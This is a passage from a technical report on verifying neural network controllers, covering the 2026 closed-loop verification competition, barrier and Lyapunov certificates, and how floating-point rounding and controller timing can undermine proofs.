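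The organisers call the competition friendly and do not rank the tools. It awards no points, unlike VNN-COMP, and has no penalties for wrong answers. Participants agree on the problems in an open online forum, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the compromises may favour some tools. Since 2023, each team has packaged its tool to run on the organisers' server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. Computing times are therefore roughly comparable between tools and between years, although some programming languages are faster than others.

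For each problem, a tool reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An ordinary simulation only approximates the plant's motion, so it isn't quite enough to falsify a requirement. CORA simulates random runs and, if one breaks the requirement, computes a reachable set around it to confirm the violation. JuliaReach also confirms its counterexamples with sets, while CROWN-Reach relies on simulation.

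CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the Illinois team behind the α,β-CROWN verifier, uses that verifier's linear bounds for the controller and Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach, written by researchers in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark, also uses Taylor models for the plant but uses zonotopes for the controller. The fourth tool, immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, assumes that the controller updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This assumption can change the verdict. NNV, the star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, competed in the first edition and in 2025, but not in 2026.

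### Five of the problems

| Problem | Requirement | Hidden neurons | Starting set | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe gap when the car in front brakes | 100 | Gap of 79 to 100 metres, each car's speed known to within 0.2 metres per second | 5 seconds, 50 decisions |
| VerticalCAS | Keep two aircraft at least 100 feet apart in height | 9 networks of 100 | Height difference of 129 to 133 feet, four possible rates of descent | 10 seconds, 10 decisions |
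| Quadrotor | Climb to a height of about 1 and stay there | 192 | Three positions and three velocities, each between −0.4 and 0.4, with no tilt or rotation | 5 seconds, 50 decisions |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that falls as the target gets closer | 512 | A square 36 units wide, each velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 | 40 seconds, 40 decisions |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and be in the goal region after 6 seconds | 128 | A square 0.2 units wide, at rest, with a fixed heading | 6 seconds, 30 decisions |

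The cruise-control problem is easier than it sounds. The car in front slows from about 32 to 23 metres per second over the five seconds. By the problem's equations, a following car that held its speed at 30.2 metres per second would still be about 67 metres behind at the end, more than the required gap of about 52 metres at that speed. It would first break the requirement between the sixth and seventh second. A proof over five seconds therefore doesn't show that the controller brakes when the car in front slows. All four tools proved the property in 2026, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

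In the docking problem, some starting states are barely within the speed limit, which is 0.2 plus about 0.002 times the distance to the target. At the corner of the starting square nearest the target, the limit is 0.403, and a spacecraft there may already be moving at 0.396. An over-approximation that overestimates the speed by 2% in the first moments includes speeds above the limit, even if the real spacecraft slows down in time.

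### The 2026 results

Entries in the table are proof times in seconds unless marked otherwise. A dash means the team reported no result. The table leaves out VerticalCAS and two easier versions of the cart problem, which all four tools proved in about seven seconds or less.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
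| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | falsified |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified | falsified | falsified | – |
| Airplane | falsified | falsified | falsified | – |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
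| Navigation, ordinary training | 411.6 | 134.9 | unknown | – |
| Cart-pole | 227.2, smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |

Sasaki and colleagues report immrax's attitude-control result as a falsification in one place and a proof in another, so the verdict is unclear. For the single pendulum, immrax falsified the property assuming continuous updates, while the other three tools proved it with updates every 0.05 seconds.

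No tool did best on every problem. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove the requirement for the full starting set, but proved it in about ten seconds after its developers shrank each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width. On the less robust double pendulum, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach succeeded and CORA failed.

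Results also depend on how the problem is set up. In the competition, CORA verified both the quadrotor and attitude control problems using continuous-time plant models. It was inconclusive on both in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, which used discrete-time models.

No tool solved the docking problem as posed. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition. The reachable sets computed by CORA also grew very large over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs stayed stable. JuliaReach proved the requirement after its developers halved the starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed from 0.396 to 0.198 and left far more room below the limit. This suggests that the narrow original margin contributes to the difficulty.

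In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to balance a pole by moving back and forth on a rail. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 decisions, ten times as many as the quadrotor's. During the last two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and rate of rotation must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA was the only tool to prove this, and only after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving about 2.6% of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues think that the frequent decisions make the tools' over-approximations looser.

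### Training a controller to be easier to verify

The navigation problem shows how training affects verification, because its two controllers have the same architecture but different training. The problem's designers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights from individual states. For the second, they represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and updated the weights from the whole set.

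CORA proved the set-trained controller safe in 2.3 seconds. The ordinary controller took 412 seconds, about 180 times as long, and CORA could prove it safe only by repeatedly splitting the set. CROWN-Reach took only six times as long on the ordinary controller as on the set-trained one, using 640 pieces instead of 25. JuliaReach proved only the set-trained controller safe, as NNV had in 2025. CORA's research group developed the set-based training, which may partly explain why CORA benefits most.

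On the double pendulum benchmark, all three tools that tried the "more robust" controller found a violation, while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach proved the "less robust" one safe. These results don't show which controller is better, because the two had different requirements. The "more robust" controller had to keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and the "less robust" one had to keep them between −1.7 and 2 for a full second.

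### Two aircraft and a requirement that nobody could meet

VerticalCAS, a relative of the ACAS Xu networks, advises pilots on climbing and descending rather than on turning. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes the height difference between the aircraft, the ownship's vertical speed and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and scores nine advisories. Each second, the system issues the advisory with the highest score, and the pilot responds with an acceleration from a short list. For an ordinary climb advisory, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

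At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The specification requires that their heights differ by more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses. Most tools cannot efficiently follow every sequence of choices, so the competition lets participants assume that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

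| Starting descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Falsified |
| 25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases. JuliaReach tried only the four cases with the middle acceleration and agreed with the other two tools on those. CORA and CROWN-Reach each took less than half a second per case.

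The pilot's choice of acceleration matters at 22.5 feet per second because the margin is small. If the network orders an ordinary climb in the first second and repeats it, then by the problem's equations a pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder and always accelerates at 7g/24 stays at least 102.8 feet away. A pilot who uses g/4 instead comes within 97.7 feet, which breaks the requirement.

At the two faster rates of descent, no controller could have met the requirement, so the four "falsified" results there are not evidence about the quality of the networks. A pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upwards at g/3, the strongest acceleration in the model, is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. At 28.5 feet per second, the same response fails from every starting height in the set.

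They also do not show that the aircraft nearly collide. A near mid-air collision in VerticalCAS requires both less than 100 feet of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. After two seconds, the aircraft are still 23 seconds from losing horizontal separation. Early in the encounter, the requirement is stricter than collision avoidance, but the proofs cover only the first ten seconds, ending 15 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation.

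Even at 19.5 feet per second, the two proofs do not establish the full specification, which covers every sequence of choices. A pilot who pulls up hard and then eases off could receive different advisories from those in either simplified case. The narrow starting set also helps the tools. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that all possible states receive the same advisory, which is much easier for a four-foot range of heights than for the range an aircraft might encounter in service.

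### From 2019 to 2026

The first edition, in 2019, had three tools and five problems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, report that each tool verified fewer than two of the five on average, even counting two cases in which the organisers had changed the controller so that a tool could handle it. In 2026, CROWN-Reach proved or falsified ten of the 12 problems, all except docking and cart-pole, if results with the simplified pilots count for VerticalCAS. CORA settled nine. The later problems are also harder, so the gain since 2019 is larger than these counts suggest.

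Most of that gain came before 2025. The 2024 edition introduced the navigation and cart-pole problems and made three older problems harder. CROWN-Reach competed for the first time that year and settled the same ten problems that it settled in 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports only one newly verified case among the returning tools, CORA's proof for the ordinary navigation controller. The solved cases were essentially unchanged in 2026, and NNV's absence made no difference because CORA had already settled everything NNV could.

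The tools became faster in some cases. CORA's time on the quadrotor fell from 215 seconds in 2024 to 30 in 2025, and NNV's time on the robust navigation controller fell from 1,903 seconds to 405. JuliaReach improved most in 2026, when its time fell from 2,399 seconds to 825 on the double pendulum and from 232 to 66 on the cart with a rotating actuator. But its 2024 times were 1,520 and 184 seconds, so part of the improvement made up for a slowdown in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues say that changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code and that the developers reworked the software in response.

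In the 2024 edition, GoTube, from the Viennese company DatenVorsprung, took a statistical approach. It estimates a tube around the system's possible trajectories and reports results at a chosen confidence level, here 90%. GoTube verified cart-pole on its full starting set in 40 seconds, the quadrotor in eight seconds, and both navigation controllers in five seconds each. It too failed to verify docking, except on a starting set half as wide. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues called the results impressive but warned against comparing them with those of sound tools. A 90% confidence level allows false verdicts that a sound method would rule out.

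### Tuned tools and small controllers

The teams know the problems in advance and adjust their tools to each one. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for all 12 problems, and JuliaReach uses a different error tolerance or splitting pattern for most of them. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed a comparison on unseen problems with no tuning allowed, but the next two editions reused the same 12. The published times therefore measure what a tool's developers can achieve on familiar problems. An engineer with a new controller might need much longer, or might not find settings that work.

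An "unknown" result is also hard to interpret. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor on the full starting set, but CROWN-Reach did so by splitting the set. Splitting might have given JuliaReach a proof too, or its computed reachable sets might have kept growing. The organisers' shared server makes results easier to reproduce, but rerunning a program would also reproduce any error in it.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs, at 12, and the most outputs, at six. Tools that verify networks without a plant can handle larger ones. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant causes much of the difficulty, citing cart-pole as an example. If so, a tool's performance on isolated networks is a poor predictor of its performance in closed loop.

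The starting sets are small as well. In the attitude-control problem, each of the six state variables starts in a range only 0.01 wide, so covering ranges 0.1 wide with boxes of that size would take a million proofs. Larger boxes might also work, but the competition doesn't test how large they can be before the proofs fail.

The time horizons are also short. The longest one for which the tools proved a requirement in 2026 was 20 seconds, and that requirement was that the cart with the rotating actuator stay within fixed limits.

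## Safety proofs without a time limit

A cruise controller may run for hours, and tracking the reachable set for that long seldom works because over-approximation errors tend to build up. The alternative is to find a set of states and prove that the system cannot leave it, which requires checking only one step of the motion.

### One step that covers all later steps

An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Suppose the state is a single number x and the next state is 0.5x + w, where w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that can take any value from −0.1 to 0.1. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next state lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The next state is therefore still between −1 and 1, so by induction the system stays in that range forever, whatever sequence of disturbances occurs.

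To prove closed-loop safety, the set has to meet three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. From every state in it, under every disturbance the model allows, the next state is also in it.

Only the third condition involves the system's motion. The proof in the first section for the simplified car had this form. Its set was all positive gaps, and the rule p + Tv > 0 kept the next gap positive.

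Not every range is invariant. From a range of −r to r, the next state can reach 0.5r + 0.1, which is no more than r only if r is at least 0.2. A system that starts between −0.15 and 0.15 can therefore leave that range in one step, reaching 0.175. It never gets past 0.2, but proving this by induction requires finding the wider range first. If every state beyond 0.25 were unsafe, r would have to lie between 0.2 and 0.25 for the range to prove safety.

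Checking the third condition is much easier than following the system for many steps, because errors have only one step in which to grow. Suppose the next state is x + u + w, and a network chooses u = −0.5x. A tool that stores only a range for each quantity computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next state might reach 1.6, and the check fails. If the tool cuts the range of x into three equal pieces, the highest computed next state falls to about 0.93, so the check succeeds and the proof covers all time. With the same arithmetic, following the car's gap closely through ten steps took about 1,200 pieces.

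### Barrier functions

With several state variables, an invariant set can have a complicated shape, so engineers usually describe it by a function. A barrier function h gives every state a number, and the set consists of the states where h is zero or more. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the condition for a plant that moves continuously. If the state x changes at the rate f(x, π(x)) under the controller π, then every state with h(x) ≥ 0 must satisfy

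∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α h(x), for some fixed α > 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The condition lets h fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. After t seconds, h is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. As before, the set must also contain every starting state and no unsafe state.

A barrier function for the cruise-control car is easy to work out by hand. Let p be the gap and c the closing speed, with the front car at constant speed. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs c²/6 metres to stop closing, so the barrier function is h = p − c²/6, or h = p when the gap is growing. The car in the first section that started 4 metres behind and closed at 5 metres per second has a negative h, about −0.17, and it collided.

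If the network brakes at a rate b, then h changes at the rate c(b/3 − 1). With α = 1, the condition says how hard the car must brake in each state. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second:

| Gap in metres | h | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.83 | The car may even accelerate, by up to 0.5 metres per second squared |
| 5 | 0.83 | Brake at 2.5 or more |
| 4.17 | 0 | Brake at 3 or more |

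A car whose network meets this condition in every state with h ≥ 0 never hits the car in front, as long as the front car holds its speed and the network updates its command continuously.

A weaker version, the control barrier function, requires only that some available action satisfy the condition in each state. The function above qualifies for any car whose brakes can deliver 3 metres per second squared, even if the car's network always accelerates. It proves that a safe action always exists, but not that the network chooses it.

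### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function keeps the system out of unsafe states. A Lyapunov function V shows in addition that the system settles at a target state x*, such as a pendulum standing upright. It works like a measure of energy that the controller drains away. For a system that moves in steps, the conditions on a set S are as follows:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in S.
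- For some κ between 0 and 1, the next state's V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), for every x in S.
- S is invariant.

For continuous motion, the second condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x). Engineers usually choose S as the states where V is below some level ρ. Since V decreases as the system moves, the system cannot leave S. Every state in S then belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

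Without the disturbance, x in the example halves at each step, so V = x² falls to a quarter of its value and κ = 0.75 works. With the disturbance, no V can fall everywhere, because a gust can push the system away from the target itself. Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a weaker condition, in which the next V can be as large as (1 − κ)V(x) plus a term that depends on the disturbance and never exceeds some ν. The set where V ≤ ρ is then invariant whenever ν/κ ≤ ρ. In the example, V = |x| gives κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, so ρ must be at least 0.2, the same limit as before.

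### Training the controller and its certificate together

For most plants nobody can write h or V down by hand, so researchers make the certificate (the barrier or Lyapunov function) a second neural network and train it alongside the controller. Ordinary training isn't enough, because a network that does well on 99.9% of test states may still violate the condition somewhere, and one violation ruins the induction. A common remedy is counterexample-guided synthesis:

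1. Train both networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.
2. Search for violations by starting from many states and moving each one repeatedly in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. Add the violating states to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more, give the condition to a verifier, which tries to prove it over the whole region.

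Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that this loop needs a good first controller, because with a poor one violations accumulate faster than training removes them. They therefore add an earlier stage based on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. This stage uses the sum of the system's distance from the target along its whole future path, rescaled to a number between 0 and 1. The number is below 1 if the system settles, because the sum is then finite, and 1 if it never settles. A network that learns this number estimates where the region of attraction ends, so the program can draw training states from both sides of the edge. Random sampling would rarely do so, since the region can be very small. For a cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the sampling box.

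Whatever the weights are, their controller formula also keeps commands within the motor's limits and, at the target, gives exactly the command that holds the system still. According to Li and colleagues, two earlier methods did not ensure that the command at the target was correct. One published controller applied a force of 0.37 at a target where the correct force was zero, so the system could not have stayed at rest there and the claimed guarantee of convergence was invalid.

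They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the cart-pole and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, training with random samples or without the first stage never produced a controller that passed simulation, the weakest check. The first stage alone produced controllers that passed every simulation, but the search still found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. Controllers trained with the full method passed both checks every time.

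Another approach, certified training, uses the verifier inside the training loop. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains the weights to minimise the worst violation over the region. The program divides the region into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the weights to improve the bounds. It splits any box whose bound stays bad. The 2026 tutorial reports that, on the planar quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one produced by counterexample-guided training.

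### Checking a whole region

α,β-CROWN takes boxes as input, but the set where V < ρ can have any shape. The tutorial therefore rewrites the stability conditions as a question about a box. For every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. Demanding that V fall throughout the box would often fail, since its corners may contain states from which no controller could recover.

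This is again an input-output property, but of one large network that contains the controller, the plant and the certificate. The network covers only one time step, whereas CLIPPER had to link up to 50 copies of the controller and plant.

Continuous motion adds three complications. The verifier must bound the gradient of V as well as V, and multiply it by the plant's motion, which loosens the bounds. It must check that the motion points inwards wherever the set touches a side of the box. It must also leave out a small core around the target, because a trained V is rarely exactly zero there and small violations remain. The proof then shows that the system enters the core and stays in it, but not that it reaches the target exactly. In the systems that Li and colleagues fully verified, the core took up less than 0.1% of the region.

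The level ρ must also be chosen. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses bisection to find the largest level that passes, with a new verification at each try. Li and colleagues instead adjust ρ during a single run. When the verifier finds a violating state, it shrinks the region just enough to exclude that state. The pieces it has already verified remain valid, so it doesn't have to start again.

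### What the tools have certified

Before 2025, researchers studying continuous-time systems mostly relied on solvers such as dReal, which handles nonlinear formulas over real numbers. Li and colleagues compared dReal with their extended α,β-CROWN. The table lists the volume of each region, averaged over five training runs, in the product of the state variables' units.

| System | State variables | Certified region | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
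|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Volume 58 | 4 seconds | 10.9 hours |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | Volume 1,169 | 4 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Volume 306 | 21 hours | No result |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | One invariant set, without convergence | 58 hours | – |

The cart-pole region has the same volume as a box about 4.2 units wide in each of the four variables. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison reached a volume below 1, but it worked in discrete time, so the two are not strictly comparable. The only cart-pole proof in the 2026 competition covered ten seconds from a much reduced starting set. That proof was for a different controller and a stricter requirement, but the contrast shows that a certificate can cover a large region with no time limit when the search for one succeeds.

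The table makes the quadrotor result look stronger than it is. The verifier checked only a very thin band around the edge of the set. This proves invariance under continuous motion, because the system would have to cross the band to leave, but it does not show that the quadrotor settles at its target. Li and colleagues claim a much larger region for this system, supported only by a search that found no violations. For a full quadrotor with 12 state variables, they simulated over a million flights from the claimed region, and all converged. However, longer searches often still found states that violated the condition.

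Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified larger certificate networks in less time. They divided the state space into triangles, or the higher-dimensional equivalent, bounded the barrier network and its gradient on each piece, and split the pieces that remained undecided. They verified all six benchmark systems over the whole state space, including a cart-pole with four state variables. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 nodes, took 145 seconds on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, while dReal ran out of time on it. The slowest run, on a network with two layers of 64 nodes, took 36 minutes and used about three million pieces.

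These were control barrier functions, so the proofs show that a safe action exists at every state in the set. They don't involve a neural controller. To certify one, the verifier would have to replace the best available action with the network's own action, and bound that network too.

The computation required rises so steeply because a certificate has to hold across a region with one dimension for each state variable. A reachability tool only tracks the states that can follow from a small starting set. That is why CORA could handle a 12-variable quadrotor for five seconds, while none of these studies certified one for all time.

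### Where a certificate falls short

The proof covers only the certified region. Someone has to make sure that the car is inside it when the controller takes over, and the region may leave out states that the vehicle meets in ordinary use. A failed search for a certificate is also weak evidence that the system is unsafe. The system that starts between −0.15 and 0.15 is safe if only states beyond 0.25 are unsafe, but a learner that keeps proposing a range of −0.18 to 0.18 will never get a proof. In higher dimensions, the certificate network may be unable to represent the right shape, training may not find it, or the verifier may be unable to confirm it in the time available.

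The certificate also holds only for the plant model in the proof, including its limits on disturbances. In the example, the range from −1 to 1 would remain invariant if the disturbance grew to 0.5, five times the stated limit, but the range from −0.2 to 0.2 would stop being invariant with any increase. So an engineer who wants protection against a slightly wrong model may prefer a set with some margin over the smallest one that works.

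Li and colleagues' proofs also rely on a model in which the controller acts continuously, but a real controller updates at intervals. The competition's single pendulum showed that this difference can change the result of verification.

### Two proofs for all time

Proofs about rule-based agents also have no time limit, for much the same reason. A model checker explores the program's states until every step leads to one it has already visited. Those states form an invariant set of the program. The cruise-control agent has only a few yes-or-no beliefs, so the checker can list the whole set exactly, without over-approximating it or searching for a suitable function. However, the theorem covers only the agent's beliefs, not what happens on the road.

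A barrier function for a neural controller can prove properties of physical distance and time, but it needs a model of the car. The rule-based design also needed one, for the stopping-distance inequality behind the agent's belief that it is safe. That inequality serves the same purpose as p − c²/6 above. People derived it, any engineer can read it, and it covers every speed in the model. A learned certificate is a second opaque network and covers only a bounded region, but it can be found for plants whose equations are too complex to analyse by hand.

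Rules such as staying left except to overtake are harder to carry over because a certificate can express them only if the state records the lane and whether the vehicle is overtaking. These additions require little extra computation for a model checker that already works with yes-or-no values. For a verifier that divides up a continuous region, they add cases to a check that took 21 hours with four variables.

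## Assumptions about arithmetic and the vehicle model

The argument for dropping the symbolic layer also depends on whether the assumptions in the neural controller's proof hold in the deployed system. These assumptions concern the onboard computer's arithmetic and the vehicle's motion.

### Rounding in the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in single precision and sixteen in double) and rounds after every operation. Most verifiers also use floating point, so their bounds can be slightly wrong, which can lead them to report a property as proved when it doesn't hold.

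Katz and colleagues accepted the risk of rounding errors in Reluplex, their simplex-based verifier, because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of pivots. Every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex recalculated its variables from the original equations and added up the differences. If the total exceeded one millionth, it rebuilt its working equations with a much shorter series of pivots. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

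Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verified result in practice. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for objects, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that uses the optimiser Gurobi. From each dataset they took 32 images for which MIPVerify had proved that small pixel changes could not alter the classification. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched for a violation near the point where the network came closest to changing its answer. They repeated the search for five standard implementations of the convolution layers.

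| Convolution method | Digits, violations out of 32 | Objects, violations out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, failed in half of its cases.

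CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Its loose bounds happened to provide a safety margin. Jia and Rinard warn against relying on such margins, and they fooled CROWN too when they could choose the network's weights.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even if a verifier made no rounding errors, its proof would apply to a network that computes with real numbers, while the onboard network uses floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor divides long sums among many units, so the order can differ between machines and even between runs.

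Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. They altered a digit classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and failed in others. One version was 98% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% accurate in 32-bit. They ran eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a component of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, on four tests of this kind. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two tests.

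Someone has to plant such behaviour deliberately. A developer who trains the controller in-house faces a milder problem, because ordinary rounding errors are tiny and matter only where a property barely holds. If the network outputs an acceleration, an engineer can treat the rounding error as another small disturbance in the closed-loop proof, and an invariant set with some margin can absorb it. The ACAS Xu networks are more sensitive because the system picks the advisory with the lowest score, so a rounding error could turn a weak left into a strong right where two scores nearly tie.

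The organisers of the 2025 network verification competition found by accident that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). They therefore scored the tools with both a strict check and one that tolerates an error of a millionth. The two rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place, held by NNV and nnenum.

Individual verdicts changed more. Excluding SobolBox, whose "proofs" rest on sampling, four tools reported a total of 51 proofs that counted as correct under the strict check and wrong under the tolerant one. These are not necessarily errors. If the limit is 1.5, for example, the tolerant check may treat an output of 1.4999995 as a violation even though the property holds by half a millionth. Kaulen and colleagues had not seen the problem in earlier competitions. They did not settle the rule for future years, and suggested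 research into counterexamples that work on all hardware. Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB file format adds to the ambiguity because it has no way to state which kind of numbers the solver should assume.

### Repairs and their costs

One remedy is for every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, which is the competition organisers' long-term goal. For the small network that computes |x|, proving that y stays below 1.5 takes two cases. With s ≥ 0, the proof lists y = x and x ≤ 1, which together give y ≤ 1. With s ≤ 0, it lists y = −x and x ≥ −1, which also give y ≤ 1. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and adds up the inequalities. This takes so little arithmetic that the checker can use exact fractions, while the verifier still searches for the proof in fast floating point.

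The work needed to produce a checkable proof depends on the number of cases. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 on 41 ACAS Xu networks, and a complete proof would have to justify every case that those splits left. Checkable proofs would expose rounding errors and bugs in the verifier, but they would still be about the network computed in exact real arithmetic.

Using exact arithmetic throughout the verifier has the same limitation. Jia and Rinard add that it would probably be too slow for the amount of computation in a network, and that they knew of no deep-learning library that could run the deployed network in exact arithmetic.

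Outward rounding takes less computation. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding can only widen the bounds. The developers of PyRAT say that their tool keeps its bounds sound in floating point. But according to Szász and colleagues, such bounds are certain to cover the deployed network only if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition as the network. If the order is unknown, the bounds can miss outputs that the network produces, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A small controller that runs on one processor core and always adds in the same order would be easier to cover than a network spread over a graphics processor. In slides from February 2026, Continental (2026), an automotive supplier that works with the Szeged group, announced a verifier that allows for changes in the order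 of addition and said that a publication would follow.

Developers can also quantise the network, which restricts its numbers to a coarse grid. For example, if all weights and node outputs are multiples of 0.1, their products and the sums of those products are multiples of 0.01. If rounding errors never exceed 0.004 and the computed sum is 0.303, the exact sum must be 0.30, and the program can round to it. Every machine then gets the same result. The coarser numbers may make the controller less accurate, and each node computes a step function with many steps, whereas a ReLU has only two linear pieces. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied the training and verification of quantised networks much less than those of ordinary ones.

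Bak and Tran round the aircraft's state to a grid for ACAS Xu, which also avoids most of the difficulty. An engineer could run the onboard computer on the same grid points as their verifier and compare the advisories. If they matched, rounding errors inside the network would no longer matter.

### A controller that acts at intervals

Whether a controller passes verification can also depend on how the model represents its timing. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, the single pendulum starts between 57 and 67 degrees from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 57 degrees from half a second to one second after the start. Three tools proved this for a network that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant between updates, while immrax, which assumed continuous updates, falsified it. Sasaki and colleagues report that, under immrax's assumption, a simulated run from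 the upper corner of the starting set did not get below 57 degrees in time.

Both verdicts are correct, because they apply to different systems. They probably differ because a held torque is slightly out of date. If the network pushes harder at larger angles, then as the pendulum rises, the held torque is the one computed for an earlier, larger angle, so the pendulum rises faster.

Modelling updates as continuous can also make a controller look safer than it is. Suppose a car sets its closing speed, in metres per second, to three times the gap in metres. With continuous updates, it slows down as it approaches and never hits the car in front. With one update per second and a starting gap of 10 metres, it closes at 30 metres per second and collides after a third of a second.

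This matters for the certificates in the previous section, since Li and colleagues proved theirs for continuous updates. An engineer could extend such a proof by bounding how far the state can move between updates. If the gap changes by at most 20 metres per second and the controller runs every 0.05 seconds, the network's command was always computed for a gap within a metre of the current one. The verifier must then check the condition for every command the network could output for gaps within that metre, which loosens the bounds.

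### Delays, disturbances and missing physics

A delay between measurement and action can make a safe controller unsafe. The car that closes half the gap every second never collides if it acts on the current gap. If its measurements are a second old and the gap starts at 10 metres, it closes 5 metres in the first second. Its next measurement is still 10 metres, so it closes another 5 and hits the car in front. A tool can include a fixed delay by storing the old measurement as an extra state variable, but extra variables make proofs much harder. The competition's problems don't clearly include such a delay. The cart-pole specification lists a "latency" of 0.02 seconds, but this appears to be the interval between decisions.

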